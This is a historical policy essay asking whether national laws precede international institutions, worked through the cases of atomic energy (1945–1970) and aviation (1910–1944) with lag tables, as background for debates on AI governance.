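# Do national rules come before international institutions? Aviation, biotechnology, the internet and AI

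## The claim that national rules come first, and how to test it

Governments control new technologies both nationally and internationally. At home they pass laws, issue regulations and attach conditions to public funding. With other governments they sign declarations and treaties, and sometimes set up a permanent body to write standards or carry out inspections, as they did for nuclear energy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A common view is that one country, often the one with the largest industry, first makes rules for its own people, and international institutions follow years or decades later. Artificial intelligence has made it a current question whether national rules come first, because governments signed summit declarations on advanced AI before many of them had passed any law on it.

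The order matters because, if long delays before international control are normal, the lack of a treaty on a new technology is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued along these lines about conflict in cyberspace. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security* (2011), he observed that the United States and the Soviet Union took decades to learn how to respond to nuclear technology. Nye (2015) concluded that international norms develop slowly, as the nuclear ones did over two decades, so progress on narrower issues need not wait for a general cyber arms-control treaty, which remained remote. In a later essay on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, he again gave a figure of about two decades, counting from the bombing of Japan to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the 1963 agreement against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

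This is a base-rate argument. If treaties usually arrive twenty years after a technology does, an observer in year five will see no treaty whether diplomacy is going well or badly, so she can infer very little from the absence of one. Writers on AI have since looked to the same histories for lessons.

Nye's two decades measure the time from the technology's arrival to the first agreement, not the time between the first national law and the first international step. Nye (2017), in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, also grants that the count for cyberspace depends on whether one starts with the origins of the internet in the 1970s or with a later date. A technology can go a long time without a treaty and still have an international body before its leading country has a law, as atomic energy did.

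### The atomic energy dates

At the end of the Second World War, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Its first law on atomic energy, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, was strict. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, along with every plant that could produce enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. Nobody else could possess such material without the commission's permission, and passing secret data abroad with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946 (U.S. Congress, 1946).

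International control with legal force came much later. The United Nations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957), the treaty that founded the IAEA, entered into force on 29 July 1957. According to the IAEA's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons entered into force on 5 March 1970, with the IAEA in charge of its safeguards.

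A simple measure makes such dates comparable. The *lag* is the date of the international step minus the date of the national rule:

lag = date of international step − date of national rule

The lag is positive if the national rule came first and negative if it came second. The lag from the American Act to the IAEA is three days short of eleven years, and from the Act to the NPT it is 23 years and seven months. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich counts in a similar way in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, which says that building the first international nuclear authority took over a decade after the war. The common claim that national rules come first looks right on these dates.

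The claim that national rules come first looks wrong if we count what governments did in the six months after Hiroshima. On 15 November 1945, Truman read reporters a statement he had just signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and William Mackenzie King (Truman Library, 1945). The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) calls the statement the first international nonproliferation proposal. In the statement's seventh paragraph, the three leaders asked for a United Nations commission on atomic energy "at the earliest practicable date" (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1945).

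The UN General Assembly created that commission on 24 January 1946 in its first numbered resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*. The UN General Assembly voting record shows 47 of the 51 members in favour and none against. The commission shared a name with the later American one but had a very different job. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada, and it could have whatever staff it needed. The Assembly told it to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals and using inspection to protect states that kept the rules. The American lag is minus six months measured against the UN commission and minus eight and a half months measured against the November declaration.

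The American statute was also influenced by these earlier international steps, and Congress wrote it expecting, or at least allowing for, an international system. In the declaration, the three leaders offered to share industrial information once there were "effective enforceable safeguards against its use for destructive purposes". Section 1 of the Act repeats that phrase, with only an "and" added. Under section 8, any later treaty that the Senate approved would override conflicting parts of the Act. Under section 10, the United States would exchange no industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that international safeguards were in place and working. According to a history of the American commission in the ICAAD archive of nuclear documents, the Act also reflected the plan for international control that the United States had put to the UN.

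### Which international step counts

Whether national rules come first therefore depends on what counts as an "international step". Five kinds of step recur across technologies, and they require very different things of governments.

- A **declaration** is a statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The November 1945 text is one.
- An **international standard or recommendation** is a set of detailed but non-binding rules that an international body issues for countries to adopt.
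- A **treaty signed** is a text that governments have agreed and put their names to, but that does not yet bind them.
- A **treaty in force** is one that enough states have ratified for it to bind those states.
- An **international institution** is a standing body with members, staff and a mandate across countries.

A treaty can enter into force long after it opens for signature. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* page records that the NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968, twenty months before it entered into force. For the IAEA's statute, the gap was nine months.

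Even if we compare only the founding of institutions with national law, the order can depend on which institution we count. The UN commission of 1946 and the IAEA of 1957 both had members, staff and a mandate, but the commission could only send recommendations to the Security Council, while the IAEA could run safeguards. The first atomic institution came six months before American law if the commission counts, and eleven years after if only the IAEA does. People who disagree about the order may therefore agree on every fact, so the date of an institution needs a note on what it could do.

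The failure of the UN commission's work also bears on the reassuring inference. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, several of which cover these early years. She reports Zaidi and Dafoe's account that, between 1944 and 1951, leading figures took seriously proposals that would normally have sounded naive. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN. Under the plan, countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation with control over the raw materials. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in her review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. *Security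 Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* likewise describes an immediate attempt at UN control that failed, followed some time later by test-ban and non-proliferation regimes.

Nye attributes the delay in reaching nuclear treaties to slow learning by states. If states in 1950 were still working out what the bomb meant, an observer could infer little from the missing treaty, but if they had already tried for a strong agreement and failed, the treaty was missing as a direct result of that failure. The length of the delay alone can't show which explanation is right. Nye could fairly answer that failed attempts are part of how states learn, and that treaties did come in the end. Still, the atomic record is much better evidence that long delays happen than that they are no cause for concern.

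### Whose national rule counts

The other choice is which country's rules to count. The **technology leader** is the country with the largest industry in the technology at the time, which for atomic energy in 1946 was plainly the United States. But the claim is often made about governments in general, and another government had legislated earlier.

New Zealand's *Atomic Energy Act 1945* became law on 7 December 1945, nearly eight months before the American Act. The government had introduced the bill three days earlier. According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, the bill made unmined uranium the property of the Crown and banned imports without a minister's consent. It also barred anyone from possessing fissionable material or atomic machinery without permission. Offenders faced fines of up to £1,000, five years in prison, or both, which one opposition member called "tremendously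 fierce and savage".

New Zealand had particular reasons to hurry. In the debate, recorded in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Bill*, the acting minister of mines told the House that government prospectors had found uranium in the gold-bearing sands of the West Coast. The prime minister, Peter Fraser, said that foreign prospectors had also been quietly looking for it and had not reported what they found. He hoped there would be no race for atomic energy.

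If New Zealand counts as the first country, the lag to the UN commission changes from minus six months to plus 48 days, so national rules came before the commission. They still came 22 days after the November declaration.

| International step | Date | Lag from New Zealand's Act (7 December 1945) | Lag from the US Act (1 August 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by the US, Britain and Canada | 15 November 1945 | −22 days | −8½ months |
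| UN Atomic Energy Commission (proposals only) | 24 January 1946 | +48 days | −6 months |
| IAEA Statute signed | 26 October 1956 | +10 years 11 months | +10 years 3 months |
| IAEA Statute in force | 29 July 1957 | +11 years 8 months | +11 years |
| NPT opened for signature | 1 July 1968 | +22 years 7 months | +21 years 11 months |
| NPT in force | 5 March 1970 | +24 years 3 months | +23 years 7 months |

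Any first-country date is uncertain, since an earlier rule may turn up elsewhere, possibly in France. *Pioniere von gestern Wegbereiter von morgen*, from the French atomic agency (CEA), dates the government's approval of the agency's founding ordinance to 18 October 1945, while an archive copy of the Journal officiel's *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945) gives 30 October. Both dates fall before the November declaration, so if France were the first country, every lag in the table would be positive. But the ordinance was meant to found an agency. A **binding national rule** is a statute, regulation or enforceable funding condition that one country adopts (or the EU adopts for its members), and it is more useful for this comparison if it puts duties or limits on the people who work with the technology. On that reading, New Zealand remains the first country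 and France is a doubtful case. Canada is also a doubtful case. The New Zealand minister mentioned that it had already taken its largest uranium deposits out of private hands, but this may have been a single takeover rather than a general rule.

It is harder to date the first rules of the **typical country**, one that neither pioneered the technology nor led the negotiations. New Zealand formally fits, but few such countries had uranium in their rivers and scientists who had joined the wartime research abroad, so no single small state can represent the rest. Hansard (1957) lists seventy countries that signed the IAEA Statute on 26 October 1956, among them Cambodia, Liberia, Monaco and Paraguay. Few of these countries can have had much atomic energy to regulate, and for many of them the agency probably came before any national statute. Confirming this would require a country-by-country check.

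Treaties also take effect for ordinary countries at different times. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Afghanistan ratified in time to be bound by the NPT from its first day. Australia ratified in 1973, Albania joined in 1990 and Argentina joined in 1995. The treaty therefore took effect for Argentina nearly 25 years after the date in the table.

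### Rules for the count

Aviation, biotechnology, the internet and AI all get the same measurement, with a few conventions that the atomic case shows to be necessary.

The national date is the day a rule became law. Proposals do not count, because including them can reverse the order. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Truman urged Congress to pass an atomic energy bill on 3 October 1945, six weeks before he signed the declaration with Attlee and King. The Senate held up that bill, and the Act that passed came after the UN commission.

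The national rule is the first binding rule the country made for the technology. Counting from a later law changes the lag. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, by De La Bruyère and Picarsic (The National Interest, 2025), treats the 1954 revision of the American Act as the domestic blueprint because it opened the field to private companies. Counting from 1954 cuts the lag to the IAEA from eleven years to about three. A later statute, in a collection of atomic energy laws at The President and the Bomb, provided for American representatives in the IAEA. It became law on 28 August 1957, a month after the agency came into being, so counting from it makes the lag negative.

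For a declaration, a standard or an institution, the international date is the day of adoption. For a treaty, it is the day of entry into force, with the signature date noted separately. A lag of a few weeks, like New Zealand's 22 days, deserves little weight because it may only reflect a parliamentary timetable.

The test also needs to include several international steps for each case, not only the most famous one. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) uses aviation, biotechnology and the internet as precedents for AI. The only international agreement it cites for aviation is the Chicago Convention of 1944, but governments had agreed on rules for international flight a generation earlier.

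## Aviation in Europe and the British Dominions, 1910–1922

Twenty-seven states signed the Paris Convention, a treaty on international flight, on 13 October 1919, and it entered into force on 11 July 1922. Several European governments had rules about flying before the signing, but most were narrow. Fuller national laws, covering registration, pilots' licences and air traffic, mostly came afterwards. The British and Australian parliaments passed such laws largely to carry out the treaty.

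### Balloons over the border

A Paris police official banned balloon flights without a permit from 23 April 1784, a year after the first hot-air balloon left the ground, according to *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War* by Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt. Ypres, Namur and Hamburg soon passed similar local ordinances, but national governments took much longer to act.

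In 1908, at least ten German balloons landed in France, carrying more than 25 people in total, most of them German officers. On 15 December, the French cabinet decided to invite other governments to a conference on the law of the air. Three months later, the government issued its own rule, a circular on foreign balloons that Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau sent out on 12 March 1909 (translated in Macbrayne, 1956, *Right of Innocent Passage*). Local officials were to hold each balloon until its crew paid customs duty, record the pilot's name and any military rank, and find out whether the crew had seen anything that might compromise national security. When a balloon came down near Longwy that summer, the police took a camera and its plates, and the customs office demanded 500 francs.

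In August 1904 Russian border guards shot down a German balloon with rifles, which outraged jurists because the balloon was outside Russian territory. On 25 July 1909 Louis Blériot flew an aeroplane from Calais to Dover without asking permission. Russian border guards fired on balloonists again in August 1910.

Some people in Britain began to worry about an invasion by air. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu told the House of Lords in April 1910 that Germany had as many airships as all other states combined. By that count, Germany was the technology leader when the French conference met.

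### The Paris conference of 1910

The Paris conference opened on 18 May 1910 with nineteen European states. France invited only European states because it seemed unrealistic that aircraft from other continents would operate in Europe, according to *The Paris Convention of 1910*, a history by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. Britain sent four delegates, some of them military, as the war secretary told the Commons (Hansard, 1910).

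In six weeks the delegates drafted a treaty of 55 articles in seven chapters, with three annexes on aircraft markings, aircraft characteristics and traffic rules. They agreed that a state could close certain zones to foreign aircraft and reserve flights between its own cities (cabotage) for its own aircraft. International airlines would need the consent of the states concerned. But the delegates never wrote Articles 19 and 20, which were to settle how far a state could restrict aircraft from other member states.

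The French, German and British delegations disagreed about how much control a state had over the air above it. The French position, which came from the jurist Paul Fauchille, was that air traffic was free and states kept only the rights they needed for their own security. Germany proposed that members' aircraft should in principle be able to take off, land and fly over each other's territory, and be treated the same as national aircraft. Britain held that each state was sovereign over its air and that landowners also had property rights there. States would admit foreign aircraft as a matter of international courtesy and could shut them all out in an emergency.

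On 29 June, the head of the British delegation, Admiral Gamble, proposed an adjournment so that his government could study the draft. The Spectator (1910) reported that two or three governments had taken fright "at the immensity of the problems involved" and that the delegates were to meet again on 29 November, but the conference never met again.

The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military planning, blamed the failure on "a very sharp cleavage of opinion" over sovereignty in the air. The air-law scholar John Cobb Cooper argued instead that the delegates broke up over the political question of whether a state that restricted foreign aircraft had to restrict its own in the same way. On his account, the only legal dispute left was over landowners' rights, and Britain had already offered to adapt its law on that point. Sand and colleagues follow Cooper,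 as does Macbrayne, who thinks the main reason was military, since Germany had the largest air fleet and was asking for equal treatment abroad.

Cooper's account fits the documents better. Germany's own draft gave rights of entry only to countries that joined the treaty, which makes sense only if states could otherwise refuse entry. Still, the theory mattered in practice because, as the Dutch delegate van der Linden pointed out, it decided who had to prove their case. If the air was free, a government had to justify turning an aircraft away, but if the state was sovereign, the pilot had to get permission. A government worried about German airships had good reason to prefer sovereignty.

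### Decrees and bilateral deals, 1910–1914

Governments turned to national rules soon after the conference failed. Brandenburg issued a decree on 10 August 1910, six weeks after the conference adjourned, and Prussia issued one on 22 October. Britain's Aerial Navigation Act became law on 2 June 1911, and France issued a decree that November. By 1914 Austria, Serbia, Germany, Russia, Switzerland and Italy had decrees too.

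The British Act shows how narrow such rules could be. Its long title gives its purpose as "the protection of the public against dangers arising from the Navigation of Aircraft". According to ICAO, it let the government close British airspace, including parts of the Channel, to foreign aircraft. It did not set up a general system for registering aircraft or licensing pilots. Sand and colleagues describe national air law in Europe before the Paris Convention as "very limited".

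Neighbouring countries also made agreements with each other. On 26 July 1913, after several incidents at their border, France and Germany exchanged letters that distinguished military from civil aircraft, set common entry requirements and provided for prohibited zones. Germany and Austria-Hungary had exchanged notes on military balloons in 1898, and in 1899 the Hague peace conference agreed to ban the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. If the agreements of 1898 and 1899 count as the first international step, international rules on flying came before all the decrees of 1910–1914. But the first covered only two countries and the second only one weapon, so neither is much like a general treaty on air navigation.

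The First World War settled the argument over sovereignty in the air. The Netherlands closed its airspace on 3 August 1914 and Switzerland did so five days later. Other neutral states protested when foreign aircraft crossed their borders. Britain had insisted on sovereignty in 1910, but when British aircraft violated Swiss airspace during the war, the government expressed regret and added that its note did not recognise any "air sovereignty".

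### The Paris Convention

By the end of the war Britain had about 22,000 military aircraft, and airlines were about to begin regular international services. Clemenceau, president of the Paris Peace Conference, proposed an aeronautical commission on 25 January 1919. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* lists its twelve members, including the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. The commission first met on 17 March and worked from British and French drafts. It had agreed on a text by September, which the U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) reproduced a month before the convention was signed.

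The negotiators worked quickly in large part because of the 1910 conference. ICAO's *History* credits that conference with all the principles in the Convention, and ICAO's longer account notes that much of the wording is similar too. The negotiators also left out Germany, whose airships had frightened the British government in 1910.

Article 1 recognised that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory. Article 2 gave members' aircraft freedom of innocent passage over each other's territory, meaning that they could cross it harmlessly if they followed the rules. Members granted this privilege only to one another. Under Article 3, a state could close areas for military reasons or public safety, but the closure had to apply to its own aircraft as well. The delegates of 1910 had failed to agree on such equal treatment, and a 1929 protocol removed this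 requirement.

The right of passage also proved weaker than it looked. Article 15 let an aircraft cross another member state without landing, along a route that state chose, but members disagreed about whether this covered regular airlines. When Imperial Airways, the British carrier, wanted to fly over the Belgian Congo and later Persia, both governments insisted on prior permission. Sir Sefton Brancker, the chief British delegate, asked for more freedom at a meeting in 1929 and lost by 27 votes to four.

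Other articles gave each aircraft a nationality and a set of papers. In the Czech Chamber of Deputies' text, a country could register only aircraft that belonged wholly to its own nationals, and no aircraft could be on two registers. If a company owned the aircraft, the company's chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors had to be nationals of that country. Members exchanged copies of new registrations and cancellations every month. Aircraft needed certificates of airworthiness, and crews needed certificates of competency and licences.

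The technical detail was in eight annexes, which had the same legal force as the articles. They covered aircraft markings, airworthiness certificates, log books, traffic rules and signals, the tests for pilots and navigators, maps and ground markings, weather reports, and customs.

### How ICAN changed the rules

The Convention also created the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), a permanent body under the authority of the League of Nations. ICAN first met on 11 July 1922, the day the Convention entered into force, and set up seven sub-commissions to work on operations, law, wireless, weather, medicine, maps and materials. ICAO, which governments created through the Chicago Convention of 1944, calls ICAN a precursor.

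ICAN could amend the annexes itself, and Bouvé (1935), in *Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention*, lists this among its specific duties. Proposals often began with officials from national aviation departments, who met at regular conferences to discuss practical problems on the new airline routes. The first eleven conferences took place between 1920 and 1922, before ICAN existed. Once ICAN was set up, the officials reported to it, its sub-commissions studied the technical questions, and ICAN amended the annex.

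Changing an article was much slower, because ICAN could only prepare an amendment and submit it to governments for ratification. The protocol amending Article 34, which set out ICAN's membership, was dated 30 June 1923, but Britain did not deposit its ratification until 20 November 1924, almost seventeen months later, according to the British treaty text, the FCDO's *Protocol relative to an Amendment to Article 34 of the Convention* (1925). Technical rules changed at that pace could not have kept up with aircraft design.

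These powers made ICAN stronger than the UN Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, which could only make proposals. But ICAN could not make a state open its airspace to a foreign airline, and governments bargained over those routes among themselves. The League of Nations had formal authority over ICAN but never tried to use it.

Membership also caused trouble. Under the 1923 text, France, Italy, Japan and the United States each had two representatives, while other countries had one. The United States never ratified the Convention. Spain stayed out because it would have had less voting power than France and Italy. In 1926 it organised a rival convention with Latin American states. This convention copied most of the Paris text but gave every member an equal vote, and only seven states ratified it.

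### From the treaty to national law

Britain's Air Navigation Act became law on 23 December 1920, fourteen months after the signing of the Convention it was meant to implement. It repealed the 1911 Act and its 1913 amendment. Its long title begins by describing it as an Act "to enable effect to be given to a Convention for regulating Air Navigation". In Britain, signing a treaty does not change domestic law, so Parliament had to legislate before the government could fully carry out the Convention.

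Australia's Air Navigation Act had received assent three weeks earlier, on 2 December 1920. Australian officials had started work on air navigation before the Convention existed. An Air Traffic Committee met in February 1919, and its chairman, Major General Legge, wanted one authority for the whole country. In May 1920 the state premiers agreed to hand control of air navigation to the federal parliament, which then passed the Act to bring the Convention into force. Regulations under the Act covered aircraft registration, licences for staff and aerodromes, regular inspections and the rules of the air.

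Canada, by contrast, legislated four months before the Paris Convention was signed. Its Air Board Act, which became law on 6 June 1919, created a board to control all flying in the country, with the power to license and to issue air regulations. This arguably made Canada the first country with rules for the whole of aviation. Canada is an exception, but a narrow one. The aeronautical commission in Paris had been at work since March with the British Empire among its members, so Canadian ministers may well have known what was in the drafts. The Act also left the detailed rules to the board, and counting from the board's first regulations would shorten Canada's lead over the treaty and might remove it.

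The table gives the lags from the main national rules to the signing of the Convention and to its entry into force.

| National rule | Date | Lag to signing (13 October 1919) | Lag to entry into force (11 July 1922) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Aerial Navigation Act | 2 June 1911 | +8 years 4 months | +11 years 1 month |
| France, air decree | November 1911 | +7 years 11 months | +10 years 8 months |
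| Canada, Air Board Act | 6 June 1919 | +4 months | +3 years 1 month |
| Australia, Air Navigation Act | 2 December 1920 | −1 year 2 months | +1 year 7 months |
| Britain, Air Navigation Act | 23 December 1920 | −1 year 2 months | +1 year 7 months |
| France, aeronautical law | 1924 | −4 to −5 years | about −2 years |

In Britain, France and Australia, the laws that actually regulated aviation came after the treaty text. If we instead count from a country's first binding rule to the treaty's entry into force, as we do for atomic energy, national rules came first, with lags of about eleven years for the pioneers. But a first rule can be trivial. Counting from Clemenceau's customs circular of 1909, which was mostly about collecting duty on balloons, would give France a lag of more than thirteen years.

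Britain and Australia legislated after the Convention was signed but before it entered into force, so their lags are negative when measured from signing and positive when measured from entry into force. The positive figures are misleading about cause, because neither parliament would have passed the same Act without the Convention. Some of the delay before entry into force came from the entry rule itself. ICAO counts fourteen ratifications by 1 June 1922, seven of them from Britain, the Dominions, Ireland and India, and the Convention took effect forty days later.

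Most countries joined later. ICAO counts 37 ratifications, so 23 came after the treaty was already due to take effect. Bulgaria joined in July 1923, Sweden and Denmark in 1927, the Netherlands in 1928 and Finland in 1931, according to a 1934 note to the *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Air Navigation*. One obstacle was the original Article 5, which barred non-members' aircraft from members' airspace. Many governments refused to ratify because the ban limited their bargaining power, and a protocol of October 1922 relaxed it.

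A typical country's lag therefore depends mainly on whether it had a decree before the war. Serbia and Switzerland did, and by the strict count their lags to entry into force are positive, at about eight years or more. Countries without such decrees could start from the treaty. Sand and colleagues report that its provisions became part of members' national legislation and inspired the growth of air law across Europe. Australia, the best-documented example, has a lag to the signing of minus 14 months. Uruguay is an extreme example. The drafters of its aeronautical code of December 1942 drew on the Convention and its annexes, along with French and Brazilian law. The code gives a lag to the signing of minus 23 years, although Uruguay may have had simpler rules earlier.

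## Aviation in the United States, from the 1926 Air Commerce Act to ICAO

American delegates helped write an international aviation treaty, the Paris Convention of 1919, and the United States signed it six years before Congress passed the country's first general law on civil flying, the Air Commerce Act of 1926. People who hold that national rules come first usually take their aviation example from the United States because the Act came eighteen and a half years before governments signed the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO.

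### Signing without ratifying

American members sat on the aeronautical commission in Paris and on all three of its sub-commissions. Bouvé, an American lawyer, reports that the United States proposed the principle of state sovereignty over the air. The peace conference's Supreme Council accepted the commission's draft in September 1919 with conditions, one of which took account of American reservations on four articles and the customs annex.

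Published accounts disagree on whether the United States then signed. The State Department's *Status of the Treaties of the Conference*, a list of the peace conference's treaties, records that it signed on 31 May 1920, the day before the signing period ended. In 1929, J. Reuben Clark, the acting secretary of state, confirmed the signing in *The Acting Secretary of State to the French Ambassador (Claudel)*, where he called his government a signatory that had not yet become a party.

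The president needed the Senate's consent to ratify the Convention. On 19 March 1920, ten weeks before the United States signed the Convention, the Senate had refused for the second time to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which created the League of Nations. ICAN came under the League, so it was a bad time to seek consent. President Coolidge did not send the Convention to the Senate until 16 June 1926, and President Roosevelt withdrew it on 12 January 1934.

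### State laws and the air mail

For most of those six years, the United States had almost no federal law on civil flying. Connecticut had passed the first state law in 1911, with the support of its governor, the jurist Simeon Baldwin. The law required owners to register aircraft and pilots to hold licences. Some other states followed with their own laws, so the rules for pilots could change at a state line.

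Connecticut's law dates from the same year as Britain's first Aerial Navigation Act and went further on licensing. Counting from it would put the first US rule about eight years before the signing of the Paris Convention. But a state law binds only one state, so it is not a national rule in the sense used for the other cases.

The U.S. Post Office began flying the mail in 1918 with its own aircraft and pilots, and it could set safety rules for them as their employer. It later built lighted airways and emergency landing fields across the country. In 1925 Congress allowed the Post Office to hire private carriers instead. Companies were soon flying mail between states, but no federal agency had general authority to check their aircraft or examine their pilots.

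The immediate push for the Air Commerce Act came from a military scandal. In September 1925 the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, and Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the heads of the army and navy of criminal negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, the board interviewed about 100 witnesses within weeks so that it could report before a House committee studying the same questions, and it finished two weeks ahead of the committee. The board recommended keeping military and civil aviation separate and having the federal government inspect aircraft, license pilots and provide navigation aids.

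The Air Commerce Act of 1926 came mostly from domestic pressure, unlike the British and Australian aviation laws of 1920. The archivist Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, calls it a triumph of Coolidge's political skill.

### What the Act contained

The *Air Commerce Act* became law on 20 May 1926. It put the secretary of commerce in charge of civil aviation and made him responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry.

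Anyone flying an aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce had to register it. Before registering a new aircraft, the secretary could demand full details of its design, the calculations behind it and its materials. He could also require regular inspections of aircraft in service, and could accept reports from the manufacturer's qualified employees. Pilots and mechanics on registered aircraft had to pass periodic examinations and hold certificates.

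The secretary also wrote the air traffic rules, including safe altitudes, and they applied to every aircraft, even those that did not need registration. When an aircraft crashed, he had to investigate the causes and publish them. Most violations carried a civil penalty of $500. Showing a false navigation light to mislead pilots could be punished with five years in prison.

An applicant who was refused a certificate could ask for a public hearing, and a refusal was invalid if the secretary missed the deadlines. The Act also let the federal government build and run lights, radio stations and emergency fields along the airways, but the government could not build airports.

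Some clauses of the Air Commerce Act resemble the Paris Convention's. Section 6 declared that the United States had "complete sovereignty of the airspace" over its territory. Foreign civil aircraft could enter only if their country gave American aircraft a similar privilege, and they could not carry traffic between American cities. A company counted as American only if its president and at least two-thirds of its directors were citizens, the same test the Convention used for registering a company's aircraft. The Act also required citizens to control 51 per cent of the votes.

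The drafters could have taken a nationality test from shipping law, but the two-thirds fraction is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Senate had printed the Convention's text in 1919, and in 1929 the German government described this ownership rule as part of the law of most countries. So part of the first US aviation statute probably came from a treaty that never bound the United States.

### Why the Senate never voted

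Coolidge sent the Convention to the Senate 27 days after he signed the Act. He had a practical reason to wait for the Act, since members of the Convention had to certify aircraft, license crews and prosecute people who broke the traffic rules, and no federal official had general authority to do these things until then.

The Act then became a reason to delay action on the Convention. In February 1929 the State Department advised the Senate to suspend consideration of it because the Department of Commerce wanted to try out its own regulations first. The secretary of state explained this and raised several other objections in a letter, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (MacCracken)*, to the head of the American delegation to a special ICAN meeting. American regulations were much simpler than the Convention's annexes, and he doubted that all of the annexes suited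 conditions in North America.

Article 5, which covered non-members' aircraft, was another difficulty because few Latin American countries had joined. The United States wanted to stay free to make its own arrangements with them, especially Panama, because of the canal. The secretary also would not accept any wording that put ICAN further under the League.

The United States still took part in ICAN's work. Its delegates went to the 1929 meeting with instructions to seek simpler annexes and the removal of the clause that let states refuse international air routes. Airlines gained no more freedom from the meeting, but an American representative approved its draft protocol, with reservations.

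The State Department's list gives no reason why Roosevelt withdrew the Convention in 1934. The 1929 letter is the best evidence for why the United States had stayed out until then. Most of the reasons in it concern particular clauses and the department's wish to keep its own regulations.

### The worry about an international lawmaker

American lawyers also worried that joining ICAN might be unconstitutional because ICAN could rewrite the annexes. Some annexes contained rules that fell under what American lawyers call the "police power", the government's authority to regulate for public safety. At a meeting of the American Bar Association's aeronautical law committee, someone suggested that ratification might give this power to ICAN, and that the Senate might have no right to consent.

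Bouvé, a member of the committee, answered the suggestion in 1935. He first conceded that the original traffic rules might in time disappear almost entirely. ICAN would then write the rules of international flight, and the member states would enforce them.

But Bouvé denied that any state had given its power away. ICAN could not punish anyone. Article 25 left penalties to each member's own laws, so an American pilot could be prosecuted only under American law. He also argued that no country could make rules for international flight by itself, so none had such a power to hand over. He added that states may make rules together by treaty and appoint a commission to draft them, and that a member that disliked the results could leave on a year's notice.

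The point about enforcement only partly answers the objection, which was about who writes the rules. A member that had voted against a new traffic rule would still be obliged to enforce it. The point about international flight is weaker still, since every country can regulate foreign aircraft in its own airspace, as Congress had done in 1926. Bouvé saw this problem and in the end relied on the treaty power. That is a reasonable basis, because the Constitution does not forbid the government to agree on rules through a commission.

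He published the article a year and a half after Roosevelt withdrew the Convention, so it is poor evidence of why the Senate had not approved the treaty. It is still useful because the same worry applies to any international body that can change its members' rules without asking each of them again.

### Havana, bilateral deals and the 1938 Act

In the Americas, the United States preferred an agreement without an international commission. Twenty-one states, including the United States, adopted the *Pan American convention on commercial aviation* (1928), usually called the Havana Convention, on 20 February 1928. The Senate approved it on 20 February 1931. Many of its articles, including the one on sovereignty, followed the Paris text, but it had no technical annexes and no commission to amend them.

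Under the Havana Convention, each country kept its own rules and told the others what they were. An aircraft's certificate had to confirm that the aircraft met the airworthiness requirements of every country named in the certificate. A pilot had to pass an examination on the traffic rules of each member country he wanted to fly over, so a pilot crossing Central America had to study a new set of rules for nearly every border. Governments gave up very little under this system and promised only to make their laws uniform "as far as possible".

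The United States relied on bilateral deals with other countries. It had an informal agreement on flying with Canada from 1920, six years before its first federal aviation law. In 1929 it proposed similar agreements to Britain, the Irish Free State, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. Like the Paris Convention, the draft agreement was based on sovereignty and equal treatment.

Congress replaced the regulatory system of 1926 with the Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938. The new law moved aviation regulation from the Department of Commerce to an independent authority, which controlled airlines' routes and fares as well as safety. After a reorganisation in 1940, the Civil Aeronautics Board handled economic regulation. This mattered at Chicago because some governments there wanted an international board with similar powers.

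### The plans that lost at Chicago

Some politicians wanted to take airlines out of national hands altogether. The idea goes back to the League's disarmament conferences of 1932–35, when many people feared that a country could quickly turn its airliners into bombers. Britain's Labour Party published a plan called *Wings for Peace* in April 1944. The idea also had a commercial motive, because the United States would end the war with a very large stock of transport aircraft.

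The United States invited the Allied and neutral governments to a conference in Chicago, which opened on 1 November 1944 with 54 states present. The Soviet Union refused to come. According to Sand, Lyon and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, delegates considered four plans:

- Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and operate all international air services.
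- Canada wanted one that would issue permits to airlines, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did in the United States.
- Britain wanted one that would fix routes, the number of flights and fares, partly to hold off American competition while its own airlines recovered.
- The United States wanted one with real powers over technical matters and only an advisory role in economic ones.

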